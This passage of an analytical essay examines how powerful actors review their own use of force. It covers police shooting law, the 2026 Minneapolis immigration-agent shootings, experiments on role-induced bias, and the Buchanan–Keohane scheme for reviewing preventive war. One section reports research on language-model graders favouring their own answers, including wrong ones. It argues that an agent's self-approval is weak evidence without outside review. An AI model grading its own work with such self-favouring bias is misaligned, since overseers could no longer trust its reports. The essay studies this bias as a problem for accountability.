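Engelmayer is deciding whether the public may read the argument for the strikes, not whether the strikes are lawful. Another lawsuit, on behalf of two families from Trinidad and Tobago, comes closer to that question, and the families' lawyers have also argued against the strikes before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*. But the administration maintains that judges can't review its finding that an armed conflict exists, and the commission can't force the US to do anything. If the courts accept the administration's view, the administration alone will make the finding on which the right to kill depends, with no binding review.

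Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands have responded in a smaller way, by taking steps to avoid sharing intelligence that could lead to a US strike. They can't punish the US, but they didn't need a court ruling or the secret memo to decide to withhold help.

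## Police force and the reasonable-officer test, 1985 to 2026

Police officers face judges who can overrule them, which governments that go to war seldom do. An officer who shoots someone can lose a lawsuit, be fired or go to prison. Courts have therefore worked out in great detail when police use of force is reasonable. They have also had to decide how far to judge a shooting from the officer's point of view. The further they go, the more they leave it to the officer to decide what was reasonable.

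### *Garner* and *Graham*

One night in October 1974, Memphis police officer Elton Hymon went to a house where a neighbour had reported a break-in. Edward Garner, a fifteen-year-old who had taken a purse and ten dollars, ran out of the back and stopped at a fence. Hymon could see his hands and was reasonably sure he had no weapon. When Garner began to climb, Hymon shot him in the back of the head.

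Tennessee law let the police use "all the necessary means" to arrest a suspect who ran away. Shooting Garner was probably necessary in this sense, since he was about to get over the fence in the dark. But the law had no test of proportionality, so it allowed the same force over a stolen purse as over a murder. A police review board and a grand jury reviewed the shooting and took no action.

Garner's father sued, and in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) the US Supreme Court set a test for such killings. It held that killing a suspect is a seizure, which the Fourth Amendment forbids if it is unreasonable. Police may kill someone to prevent an escape only if they have good reason to believe that the person threatens others with death or serious injury. Justice White, writing for six of the nine justices, said Hymon could not reasonably have believed this of someone "young, slight, and unarmed". The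 dissenters thought the majority had underrated the seriousness of burglary and the difficulty of deciding on the spot. Abraham Tennenbaum estimated in 1994 that police killings fell by about 16% after the ruling, though American policing was also changing in other ways at the time.

William Rehnquist, one of the dissenters, wrote the court's opinion in the next big case, *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car. Other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his friend's explanation and threw him into a police car. One of them thought he was drunk, according to a training text by FLETC, the federal government's police training centres. By the time Connor learned that nothing had happened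 at the shop, Graham had a broken foot.

The lower courts had rejected Graham's claim under a test that depended partly on whether the officers had acted maliciously. Rehnquist replaced it with an objective test for all force that the police use in arrests and other stops. He listed three factors: how serious the suspected crime is, whether the suspect is an immediate threat to anyone, and whether the suspect is resisting arrest or trying to escape. Judges must take the viewpoint of a "reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight, and allow for how often the police have to make split-second decisions.

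The officer's sincerity is no defence. Connor may honestly have believed that Graham was a shoplifter, but as FLETC explains, a court should ask whether a reasonable officer could have believed it. The word "could" makes the test lenient, because a court may still find that firing was reasonable even if nine good officers out of ten would have waited.

Courts also need evidence of what reasonable officers do. It often comes from former officers testifying as experts or from training manuals that the police wrote, so the profession helps set the standard for judging its members. That is sensible up to a point, because jurors don't know how fast a person can draw a gun. But this kind of test requires other officers to compare the defendant with. A dominant agent may have no peers, so its critics would have to imagine a reasonable version of it.

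An officer who fails the test may still not have to pay damages. Under a separate doctrine called qualified immunity, American courts dismiss claims for damages against officials unless earlier decisions had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful.

### How much of the event counts

In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls on the car he was driving. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car. About two seconds later he began firing into the car, killing Barnes with two shots.

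Barnes's mother sued. The regional federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had a "moment-of-threat" rule, under which judges considered only the instant when the officer faced the danger. Lexipol's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects 5th Circuit's 'Moment-of-Threat' Rule* reports that the court would not consider anything before those last two seconds, including Felix's decision to jump. Felix won because an officer clinging to a speeding car could reasonably fear for his life. *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* recounts that the trial judge worried this view was too narrow but felt bound by it. One of the appeal judges openly criticised the rule.

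In May 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Fifth Circuit's "moment of the threat" rule. Kagan (2025), in *Barnes v. Felix*, held that judges must assess the "totality of the circumstances", which has no time limit. Earlier events may help either side. A driver's sudden movement looks more dangerous if he has just threatened to kill someone, and less so if he has calmly explained that his papers are in the boot. Judges in at least three other circuits had also been using the narrow rule, according to *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Fifth Circuit's "Moment of the Threat" Doctrine*, a note by Weil, a law firm that had filed a brief in the case.

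The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Felix had acted reasonably or how much an officer's role in creating the danger should count against him. The defender who destroys the Taser and then has only a gun left raises the same problem. When Felix fired, he may have had no gentler way to protect himself, but two seconds earlier he could have let the car go. Brett Kavanaugh and three other justices added that letting a driver go can be dangerous too, since an officer rarely knows why someone is fleeing.

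### Honest mistakes in English law

In England and Wales, section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 gives more weight to the defendant's own beliefs. When a defendant claims self-defence, jurors must judge the force by the circumstances as the defendant honestly believed them to be. The belief can be mistaken, even unreasonably so, unless the mistake came from voluntary intoxication. Jurors may treat an unreasonable belief as a sign that the defendant is lying. If they think the belief may have been sincere, they must accept it, but they still decide for themselves whether the force was proportionate to the threat the defendant perceived.

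The rule covers police officers and shopkeepers alike, but officers can face a misconduct hearing as well as a criminal trial. In December 2015 a Metropolitan Police marksman, known publicly as W80, shot Jermaine Baker dead in a car in north London. Baker was taking part in a plot to free a prisoner on the way to court. W80 said he thought Baker was reaching for a gun. Baker had no gun on him, though there was an imitation one in the back of the car. Prosecutors decided against charging W80, but the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, wanted him to face a misconduct hearing.

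W80 argued that the hearing should use the criminal test, so that an honest mistake would clear him. In July 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that misconduct panels should instead use the test from civil law, under which a mistaken belief excuses an officer only if the mistake was reasonable. In October 2025, after a review it had commissioned, the government said it would move misconduct cases to the criminal test.

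Police representatives had argued that officers wouldn't volunteer to carry guns if they could lose their careers over a mistake that no jury would punish. This is a real risk, since British firearms officers are volunteers. But the criminal test is lenient because it is terrible to imprison someone who meant no wrong, and a misconduct panel can't send anyone to prison. An officer who makes unreasonable mistakes about who has a gun may be unfit to carry one even if he or she is innocent of murder.

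### One shooting from five viewpoints

Suppose an officer stops a driver at night for a broken tail-light. The driver says he is diabetic and needs to get his insulin pen. The officer is listening to the radio and doesn't take this in. Ten seconds later the driver pulls a dark object from his jacket, and the officer, honestly believing it is a gun, shoots him dead.

| What the judge goes by | Was the shooting reasonable? |
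|---|---|
| The true facts | No, because the driver threatened nobody |
| The officer's honest belief (section 76) | Probably yes |
| The officer's belief, if honest and reasonable (W80) | Probably no, because the officer should have listened |
| A reasonable officer's view of the last two seconds (the rule before *Barnes*) | Probably yes |
| A reasonable officer's view of the whole stop (*Barnes*) | Probably no |

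The five judges agree on all the facts. If a passing lorry had drowned out the driver's words, the officer's mistake would have been reasonable, and only the judge who goes by the true facts would still condemn the shooting.

A dominant agent would do best under the honest-belief test. If it sincerely put the chance of disaster at the facility at 5%, a judge would have to start from 5%, even if the evidence supported only 1%. It would also benefit from a judge who considered only the day of the strike and ignored the months in which the agent could have gathered better evidence or offered to inspect the site. It has a weak claim to the allowance courts make for split-second decisions, because it had plenty of time.

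### Who investigates the police

All these tests depend on facts, and in most complaints about police force, other police officers establish those facts. It is hard to measure how much this affects the outcome. Matthew Hickman's *Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (2006), a report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, used a national survey of agencies with at least 100 officers. These agencies received about 26,600 complaints about force in 2002 and upheld 8% of those they had resolved.

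Hickman also compared city police departments that had a civilian complaint review board with those that had none. Both groups upheld about 0.7 complaints per 100 officers. Departments with a board upheld a smaller share of their complaints, 6% compared with 11%, but they also received more, 11.9 per 100 officers compared with 6.6. The smaller share does not by itself show that boards made the police harder to hold to account.

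These figures have several possible explanations. People may complain more readily when they expect an outsider to listen, which would bring in more complaints that are weak or hard to prove. Cities may also set up boards because their police are unusually violent, in which case the same number of upheld complaints would be a worse result. Or the boards may have done very little, since many can only review what police investigators have already found. The survey can't separate these explanations because boards weren't assigned to cities at random and the complaints differed too. An experiment that randomly assigned similar complaints to police investigators or outsiders would be much more informative.

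There is a decent case for internal review, partly because of reviewers' expertise, which Vermeule thinks can be worth some loss of impartiality. Police investigators know how officers train, which radio logs exist and what a misleading report looks like. A department can order its officers to answer questions or lose their jobs, while a prosecutor has to respect their right to silence. Since *Garrity v. New Jersey* in 1967, prosecutors can't use answers given under that threat. Internal reviewers can also find that a shooting was lawful but badly planned, and then change the planning.

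The argument against internal investigation is that investigators judge colleagues whose help they may need next month, and work for an employer that may have to pay damages if they find fault. Experiments also suggest that people judge their own side too kindly. Even if an investigator is impartial, their boss may not be. It seems best to let insiders investigate to learn from what happened, provided that someone outside can reach a separate verdict from the same evidence, which outsiders in Minneapolis couldn't get this year.

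### Three shootings in Minneapolis

From December 2025 to February 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) carried out an immigration operation in the Minneapolis area, its largest ever. In January, DHS agents killed two American citizens there and wounded a Venezuelan man.

On 7 January Jonathan Ross, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot Renee Good in her car. The same day Kristi Noem, then head of DHS, called Good's actions domestic terrorism. Agents said that she had driven at them, but News From The States reports that video shows her wheels turned away from them when she was shot. On 24 January two border officers killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse. Within hours DHS suggested that he had come to massacre officers. An officer had reportedly taken a gun from him before the shooting. DHS called both killings self-defence, according to JURIST's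 *Minnesota county prosecutor files charges against ICE agent in shooting incident* (2026).

Minnesota is in one of the circuits that used the moment-of-threat rule until *Barnes*. Under that rule, a court hearing a constitutional claim about Good's death would have looked only at the instant when the car moved. A court can now also consider why Ross was standing near the front of the car, and what Good had done and heard before she drove off.

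The case of the wounded man shows that an agency's first account can be unreliable. Christian Castro, another ICE agent, shot Julio Sosa-Celis on 14 January. ICE announced the next day that Sosa-Celis and another man had beaten an officer with a broom handle and a snow shovel, and federal prosecutors charged both men. They dropped the charges in February because new evidence contradicted the story. Todd Lyons, then the acting head of ICE, said video showed that two agents had apparently given false sworn testimony. The agency's correction supports the case for internal review, although it depended on video. No comparable correction has followed in the cases of Good and Pretti.

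### The fight over evidence

The FBI at first planned to investigate Good's death jointly with Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, but within a day it shut the state out. State and county prosecutors then asked the public to send them videos and other evidence. Mary Moriarty, the chief prosecutor of Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, gave the federal government until 17 February to hand over its files on Good. The government formally refused that week, according to Klasfeld's *Saturday Rewind* (2026). The county and the state sued on 24 March.

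They got most of what they wanted on 13 July, more than six months after Good's death. *Hennepin County Attorney's Office announces two-way evidence sharing* (2026) reports that they received hard drives of evidence on all three shootings, along with Good's car. In return, the state gave federal prosecutors its own files.

The delay probably mattered. Moriarty's office charged another ICE agent with assault in April over a February incident on a highway. *Hennepin County Attorney's Office charges ICE agent* (2026) attributes the speed to the state police being able to investigate "without obstruction or interference". But the missing evidence can't explain everything. Moriarty said in February that her office was "in good shape" to decide on charges over both deaths with or without federal help (Day, *State 'in good shape' to consider charging federal agents*). She also charged Castro in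 May, two months before the files arrived.

In addition to withholding evidence, the federal government has claimed immunity for the agent who shot Good. Vice President JD Vance said the day after her death that the immunity was "absolute". Moriarty has said that federal officers have no immunity from state charges in Minnesota. Both claims overstate the law. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court freed a US marshal whom California had arrested for killing a man who attacked a judge. It held that a state can't punish a federal officer for carrying out federal duties if he did no more than was "necessary and proper". The immunity therefore depends on much the same question as the trial would, and a judge has to answer it, whereas an answer from the agent's own government would be self-certification.

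The Justice Department's civil rights division declined to investigate Good's killing, and four senior prosecutors resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *Is ICE Agent Jonathan Ross Going to Jail for Shooting Renee Good?*. The department did look into Pretti's death, and investigators were still interviewing witnesses in September. That month it charged Castro with making false statements, but not with violating Sosa-Celis's civil rights. Matthew Evans, a federal prosecutor on the case, had wanted the more serious civil rights charge. *Trump's DOJ Blocked Serious ICE Shooting Charge* (Rose and Mannix, 2026) quotes an email in which he blamed the department's leaders and wrote that he "fought it as hard as I could". A person familiar with the investigation disputed this, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the civil rights inquiry was continuing and that nobody had made a final decision.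 Evans has lost his job and is under investigation for alleged obstruction.

If Evans is right, an insider who knew the case judged against the agent, and more senior insiders overruled him, so the problem wasn't a lack of expertise. Similarly, senior insiders reportedly overruled the military lawyer who objected to the boat strikes.

Neither the federal government nor Minnesota has announced charges over the deaths of Good and Pretti. Good's family sued the government and several immigration officials for wrongful death on 1 October, according to Scripps News' *Renee Good's family sues US government, immigration officials over her killing* (2026). Moriarty did not run for re-election, so the decision on state charges may fall to Cedrick Frazier, a former public defender. He won the race to succeed her by about 8,300 votes out of more than 500,000, according to MPR News' *Frazier narrowly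 defeats Folk in race for Hennepin County attorney* (2026).

Castro faces four state counts of assault and one of falsely reporting a crime. Moriarty's office expected him to try to move the case to federal court. County prosecutors would still prosecute it there under Minnesota law, and the president could not pardon him if he were convicted.

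## Experiments on people and AI models judging their own conduct

When an agency says that its own officers acted in self-defence, as DHS did in Minneapolis, the officials making the claim may be lying, protecting colleagues or honestly mistaken. Real cases seldom reveal which. Psychologists can look for honest mistakes by giving people a task in which they have no reason to lie.

### Hitting back harder

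Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, had pairs of people press on each other's fingers. A motor began each trial by pressing one person's left index finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of an AA battery. That person then pressed the other's finger for three seconds, trying to match the force they had just felt. The other person then did the same, and they alternated for eight turns. Neither knew what instructions the other had received.

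The force rose in all six pairs, by an average of 38% per turn. At that rate, it grows about 13-fold over eight turns, from 0.25 newtons to about 3.3, the weight of a full drinks can. Participants would have had good reason to think their partners were breaking the rules.

To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested 12 more people individually. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and the person tried to reproduce the force by pressing that finger with their right hand. They consistently pressed too hard, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. The proposed explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations our own movements will cause and filters out part of them, which makes sensations from outside stand out. A force we produce then feels about half as strong as an equal force from somebody else, so we press harder to match it. With the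 joystick, the hand doesn't produce the force directly, so the brain doesn't make the prediction.

Six pairs is a small sample, and later work suggests that the escalation stops. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, started some exchanges at up to 10 newtons. In 16 pairs separated by a curtain, people returned too much force when it was small and too little when it was large, so the exchanges settled at around 2 to 3 newtons. In another 15 pairs, who sat face to face, 22 of the 30 people gave back much less force than they had received. *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* also reports no escalation among couples who blasted each other with noise, although partners tended to match each other's level.

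The experiments show that someone can hit back harder than they were hit while sincerely believing they are returning the same force, although honest people don't inevitably escalate.

### Taking a side in a damages claim

Judging a shooting or an air strike usually means reading a file of evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Colin Camerer and the law professor Samuel Issacharoff studied how taking a side affects the way people read evidence. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a payment.

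*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture slides (Autor, 2006), describes the stakes. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, and every five minutes without agreement cost both sides $5,000 in pretend legal fees. If they never agreed, the award was $30,560, the amount a real judge had chosen after reading the same file. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the judge's award and earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000.

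Some students learned their role before reading the case file, and others only afterwards. Those who knew their role first disagreed more about what the judge would award and settled less often. This suggests that much of the bias arises when people read the evidence already knowing which side they are on.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same case with 98 business students, who all knew their roles from the start. In 26 pairs, the motorcyclists expected the judge to award $21,783 more, on average, than the drivers did, and nine pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. The gap fell to $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune.

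The original effect may be much smaller than it looked. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, settlement was less common when participants knew their role before reading the file, but the effect was substantially smaller. In their Bayesian analysis, most of the weight was on there being no effect. They still consider the replication successful, which seems too favorable a reading of these results.

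The evidence that roles distort predictions is stronger, and the distortion appears even when people have nothing to gain. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading American law schools. Students randomly assigned to a role argued an insider-trading case as if before the Supreme Court and then predicted who would win. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. Most students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Asking some students to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

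Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to do much to correct the bias that comes from taking a side. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) asked 149 students in Germany to prepare a theft case as interns for the prosecution or the defence. The students then dropped the role and predicted how a real court had decided the case, with €5 for a correct answer. Those who had worked for the prosecution were 14 percentage points more likely to predict a conviction. The bias remained in a later experiment that offered €100. Engel and Glöckner think that people fit the evidence into a coherent story and then underrate anything that conflicts with it. They also mention findings that such distortions fade with time. If so, an official who argued for a strike should not review it the following week.

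Listing weaknesses is the most promising remedy, but it has limits. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) tested it on law students in a sample of 468 from 12 American schools. It reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would do, but not in their judgements of what would be fair. This may matter for force because, as Uniacke argued, judging necessity is mostly prediction, while judging proportionality means comparing values. The exercise might help the dominant agent notice that the blockade would have removed most of the risk from the facility, but leave it just as biased about whether removing the rest was worth 95 more deaths. Stark and Milyavsky also report that the technique failed in a study of practising lawyers with real cases, perhaps because they cared more about the outcome.

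### From students to governments

The finger experiment is only an analogy for what governments do. A minister who orders an air strike is more like a participant using the joystick, which mostly eliminated the error. Institutions can also make honest mistakes about their own force, but for other reasons. In Iraq, for example, aerial video led the coalition to undercount civilian deaths.

The results about taking sides should apply more widely, because officials take sides as part of their job. One of the oldest experiments comes closer to judging force. In 1954 Hastorf and Cantril asked Princeton and Dartmouth students to count the fouls in a bad-tempered football game between the two universities. Babcock and colleagues report that the students counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did.

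Professional experience doesn't seem to cure the bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes it in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995) reports that the only over-optimistic subjects were those playing roles they knew well from experience. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of 2,000 California trials in which clients and lawyers often turned down offers better than what they later won. The lawyers' years of experience made no difference, but the study covered only cases that had reached trial, so it missed the lawyers who judged their chances well and settled. Professionals can differ from students in other ways. Clark (2015) reports that experienced decision-makers were less willing than students to accept low offers in a bargaining game.

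Unlike all these people, a dominant agent has no judge to worry about. The students in the damages case knew that a judge's award would apply if they failed to agree, which gave them a reason to view the file as someone else would, but they were still biased. None of these experiments gave one side control over the other, so they don't show whether dominance makes the bias worse. Governments do have one advantage over the students, because they can pay someone else to list the weaknesses, as with the navy analyst who looks for errors in the air force's 5% estimate.

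### AI models grading their own answers

AI researchers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, because this is cheap, consistent and easy to scale. Sometimes the grader compares another model's answer with its own. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reviews early studies in which models systematically favoured their own answers. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that leading models could recognise their own output and also favoured it. Models that were better at recognising their output favoured it more, and further training could strengthen both the recognition and the preference.

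A strong model that picks its own answer 80% of the time may do so because its answer is usually better. To check, researchers have compared models' choices with human preferences, with known correct answers, and with the judgements of models that didn't write either answer.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses such verdicts to divide self-preference into two parts. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the model's own answer really is better. Let *m* be the share of those comparisons in which the model picks its own answer, and let *u* be the share of the remaining comparisons in which it picks its own answer anyway. The model's overall bias is how often it picks itself minus how often it should, which works out as

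bias = (1 − *a*)*u* − *a*(1 − *m*).

The first term covers cases where the model wrongly picks its own answer, and the second covers cases where it wrongly rejects its own answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's answer is better in 80 of 100 comparisons. It wrongly picks itself in 12 of the other 20, so *u* is 60%, but it also wrongly rejects 12 of its 80 better answers. It therefore picks itself exactly 80 times, and its overall bias is zero even though it favours itself in most of the cases it should have lost. For this reason, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* treats *u* as the measure of harmful bias. Likewise, the important question for someone reviewing force is how the agent judges the cases it got wrong.

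*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tests this on questions with known answers. Models still favoured some of their own wrong answers, particularly on questions where they performed badly. This makes sense, because a model that lacked the knowledge to answer correctly probably still lacks it when grading. A check would be most useful in these same cases. If the dominant agent misread the satellite pictures of the facility, it may well misread them again in its review. The bias shrank when models wrote out long reasoning before judging.

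Judging whether force is reasonable, like grading an essay, has no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies self-preference, the tendency of AI models to favor their own answers, on open-ended tasks that also lack one. It tries to reduce this tendency by changing the style of the answers and the data used in later stages of training.

These studies are limited evidence of how an advanced AI would judge its own use of force. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, which judged answers rather than actions and had nothing to gain from a good grade. Newer models are much stronger and make fewer mistakes, so they have less to excuse, but they may not notice the mistakes they still make. If models favour work that they recognise as their own, a second copy of the same model would also be a poor outside reviewer.

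An AI is easier to assess than a government in one respect, because researchers can give it thousands of test cases with known answers and measure how often it approves of its own errors. The results are useful as long as the AI judges real cases the same way it judges the test cases.

### What an agent's approval is worth

Suppose that 70 of a dominant agent's 100 uses of force are reasonable. The agent reviews them all and approves 98% of the reasonable ones and 90% of the unreasonable ones. An outside reviewer approves 90% and 20%. (These numbers are also invented.)

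| | Agent's own review | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable uses approved, out of 70 | 68.6 | 63 |
| Unreasonable uses approved, out of 30 | 27 | 6 |
| Chance that an approved use was reasonable | 72% | 91% |
| Chance that a rejected use was unreasonable | 68% | 77% |

Before any review, a given use of force has a 70% chance of being reasonable. The agent's approval raises that chance only to 72%, while the outside reviewer's raises it to 91%. To calculate this, the odds before the review are multiplied by the ratio of the reviewer's approval rate for reasonable uses to its approval rate for unreasonable ones. The odds start at 70 to 30, or 2.33. The agent's ratio is 98/90, or 1.09, which raises them to 2.54. The outside reviewer's ratio is 4.5, which raises them to 10.5.

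The agent's approval can be worth this little even if it sincerely believes every verdict, as the students who had argued for the government did. If it approved only 20% of its unreasonable uses of force, its approval would be worth slightly more than the outsider's. The outsider also wrongly rejects seven reasonable uses of force where the agent rejects about one. These mistakes would be serious if each rejection sent somebody to prison.

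The agent's admissions are much more informative than its approvals. When it rejects one of its own uses of force, the chance that the use was unreasonable rises from 30% to 68%. This is why ICE's statement that two of its agents had apparently given false testimony deserved attention. But the agent in the example rejects fewer than five uses in 100, while the outside reviewer rejects 31.

People often can't observe these rates. They may know only that the agent approved about 96 of 100 uses of force, which a perfect judge would also do if 96 of them had been reasonable. Similarly, police departments that upheld 8% of complaints about force could have had careful officers or lenient investigators. Someone else can find out by re-examining a random sample of approved cases. If an accurate reviewer re-examined 50 of the agent's approvals, about 14 should be unreasonable, whereas none of a perfect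 judge's would be. A sample of 50 is therefore enough to tell these two agents apart, and the reviewer doesn't need the power to punish the agent.

The outside reviewer needs evidence that the agent hasn't shaped. In an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), which Autor describes, people played detectives questioning suspects about a mock theft. Some detectives heard beforehand that 80% of suspects were guilty, and others that 20% were. Outsiders who listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt and 30% when the detective had expected innocence. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that investigators can pass on their bias through the evidence they collect. If relying on the agent's files led the reviewer to approve 60% of unreasonable uses of force instead of 20%, the reviewer's approval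 would raise confidence that the force was reasonable only to 78%.

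## Proposals after the Iraq war for making powerful states answer

In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq without the UN Security Council's approval. Its main justification was that Saddam Hussein's government had weapons of mass destruction. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) recounts that the invaders found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. France, Germany and Russia had tried to deny the war legitimacy, but Grant and Keohane judge that the US was "largely immune from sanctions".

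Force is *preventive* if it aims to stop harm that is neither happening nor imminent. The strike on the facility would be preventive. A complete ban on such force would be simple, but waiting can make a threat harder to stop. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 Germany was also harder to stop.

### The 2004 scheme

That example comes from Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), which looks for something between a ban and leaving the decision to the attacker. Buchanan is a philosopher, and Keohane is the political scientist who wrote with Grant. Their scheme has five parts:

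1. **A contract.** A state that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of other states. It can't get authorisation without one.
2. **A case.** Before attacking, the state presents its evidence to the Security Council.
3. **A later review.** The state agrees in advance that an impartial body will examine the war afterwards. The body asks whether the state's claims were accurate and whether its force was proportionate.
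4. **Penalties for whoever was wrong.** If the review goes against the attacker, the attacker pays. If it vindicates the attacker, the states that opposed the war pay.
5. **A fallback.** If the Security Council blocks the war, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own reviews before and after.

The self-defence reports that states already send to the UN Security Council don't have to meet any criteria, and nothing happens if a report is bad. Buchanan and Keohane want someone other than the attacking state to write the report. If it went against the attacker, the attacker would owe compensation and lose much of its say over any territory it occupied.

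They also anticipate two ways a strong state might escape. It could refuse to pay, so they suggest that it deposit assets with a third party before the war, as the US and Iran did in the 1981 settlement that ended the hostage crisis. A permanent member of the Council could also veto the review. To prevent this, the Council would decide beforehand that votes on the reviewers, their report and the penalties are procedural, which would exempt them from the veto.

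The most unusual part is the penalty for opponents. According to Banta's *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018), states that had wrongly opposed a war might have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace. This makes some sense, since a state that can block action without consequence has little reason to examine the evidence carefully. But the penalty would be unfair to a state that voted no because the attacker had shown it weak evidence and kept the good evidence secret, so reviewers would have to judge opponents on the evidence those states had seen.

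The reviewers would also find some claims much easier to check than others. Inspectors can search for stockpiles, but they can't check the 5% estimate for the facility that way. If only checkable claims led to penalties, governments would soon learn to state their claims as probabilities. The reviewers would then need to see the analysis behind the number as well as the ruins.

### Iraq under the scheme

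Suppose the scheme had existed in 2002, and the US had signed a contract and deposited, say, $150 billion. When Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, the US would have promised to answer for the accuracy of his speech.

It is hard to say what a coalition of democracies would have decided if the US had turned to it after France threatened a veto. Britain, Spain and Australia supported the war, while France and Germany opposed it, so the result might have depended on who belonged to the coalition and how many votes the US needed. Brookings' *Preventive War a Useful Tool* argues that a government should hesitate if it can't persuade other democracies, and gives Iraq as an example.

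If the coalition had approved the invasion, an impartial body would have searched Iraq afterwards. The American-led Iraq Survey Group did the actual search and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, a finding that deserves to be believed because it went against American interests. The impartial body would have found Powell's claims false. It would then have had to decide whether a reasonable mistake counts as a defence, the same question that British judges faced over the police marksman W80. Buchanan and Keohane seem to allow for that defence. They wrote that, nine months after the invasion, it was arguable that the US had shown neither that the weapons existed nor that there had been good reason to believe they did.

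The US would probably have forfeited some or all of its deposit and lost control of many decisions about the occupation to other states. If the weapons had been found, France and Germany might have had to pay instead.

The deposit might not have prevented the war if American leaders sincerely believed Iraq had the weapons, since people who are sure they are right don't expect to lose a review. But it would have given them a reason to test their weakest evidence. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, said they needed months, not years, to finish. Waiting a few months would have been a small burden for a government with $150 billion at stake.

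### Two objections

Steven Lee's *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) argues that Buchanan and Keohane's scheme overlooks the state being attacked. Normally you may attack someone in self-defence because of what they are doing to you. Lee thinks Buchanan and Keohane never explain what makes a state liable to be attacked when it is only expected to attack and hasn't yet done so. He adds that force is generally not a last resort if the aggression hasn't begun.

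Lee's objection is a good one because the later review mainly tests the attacker's forecast. Even if you correctly forecast that your neighbour will assault you next year, that doesn't obviously entitle you to break his legs today.

The best reply is Buchanan's later one, reported by Banta, that a target may already be doing something wrong by "wrongfully imposing a dire risk" on others. Criminal law similarly punishes people for conspiring to commit a murder that hasn't happened. If the facility's owners are building a weapon for a massacre, they have already wronged their intended victims. But if the facility is an ordinary laboratory where an accident might happen, they may have done nothing wrong, and Lee's objection still applies, as it does to the cleaners in either building. So the reviewers should ask what the target had already done, as well as whether the attacker's prediction was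 accurate. Buchanan and Keohane could add this question without changing the rest of the scheme.

*Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), a reply to Lee in the same issue of the journal, acknowledges that toppling a government carries considerable risks but says the proposed institutions would help keep such wars proportionate. Banta doubts this and tests it by imagining an Iraq war that fully satisfies the scheme. In his version, Iraq really has the weapons and links to terrorists, a coalition of democracies approves the invasion, and the later review vindicates the US.

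Banta thinks the aftermath would have been much the same. The real war led to an estimated half a million Iraqi deaths, mostly after the initial invasion. Research on occupations suggests that keeping order takes about 20 soldiers per 1,000 residents, or about 500,000 for Iraq's 25 million people. The US never had even 200,000 there. But if it had asked for 500,000 before the war, Iraqis and many others would have suspected it of planning a conquest. It would therefore still have gone in with too few troops, and looting and insurgency would have followed. The scheme also would not have stopped the American administrator from dissolving the Iraqi army, which put some 400,000 soldiers out of work.

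Buchanan answers that such predictions assume today's incentives, which the scheme would change. This is partly convincing. The review covers proportionality, so it could count deaths during the occupation, and an attacker with a deposit at risk would have more reason to plan for them. But a review held after one year would have missed the worst sectarian killing in Iraq, which began in February 2006, almost three years after the invasion. The third party would have to keep the deposit for perhaps five or ten years. Allied troops might also make a large occupying force look less like an American conquest, though Banta is right that many Iraqis would have resented any occupier.

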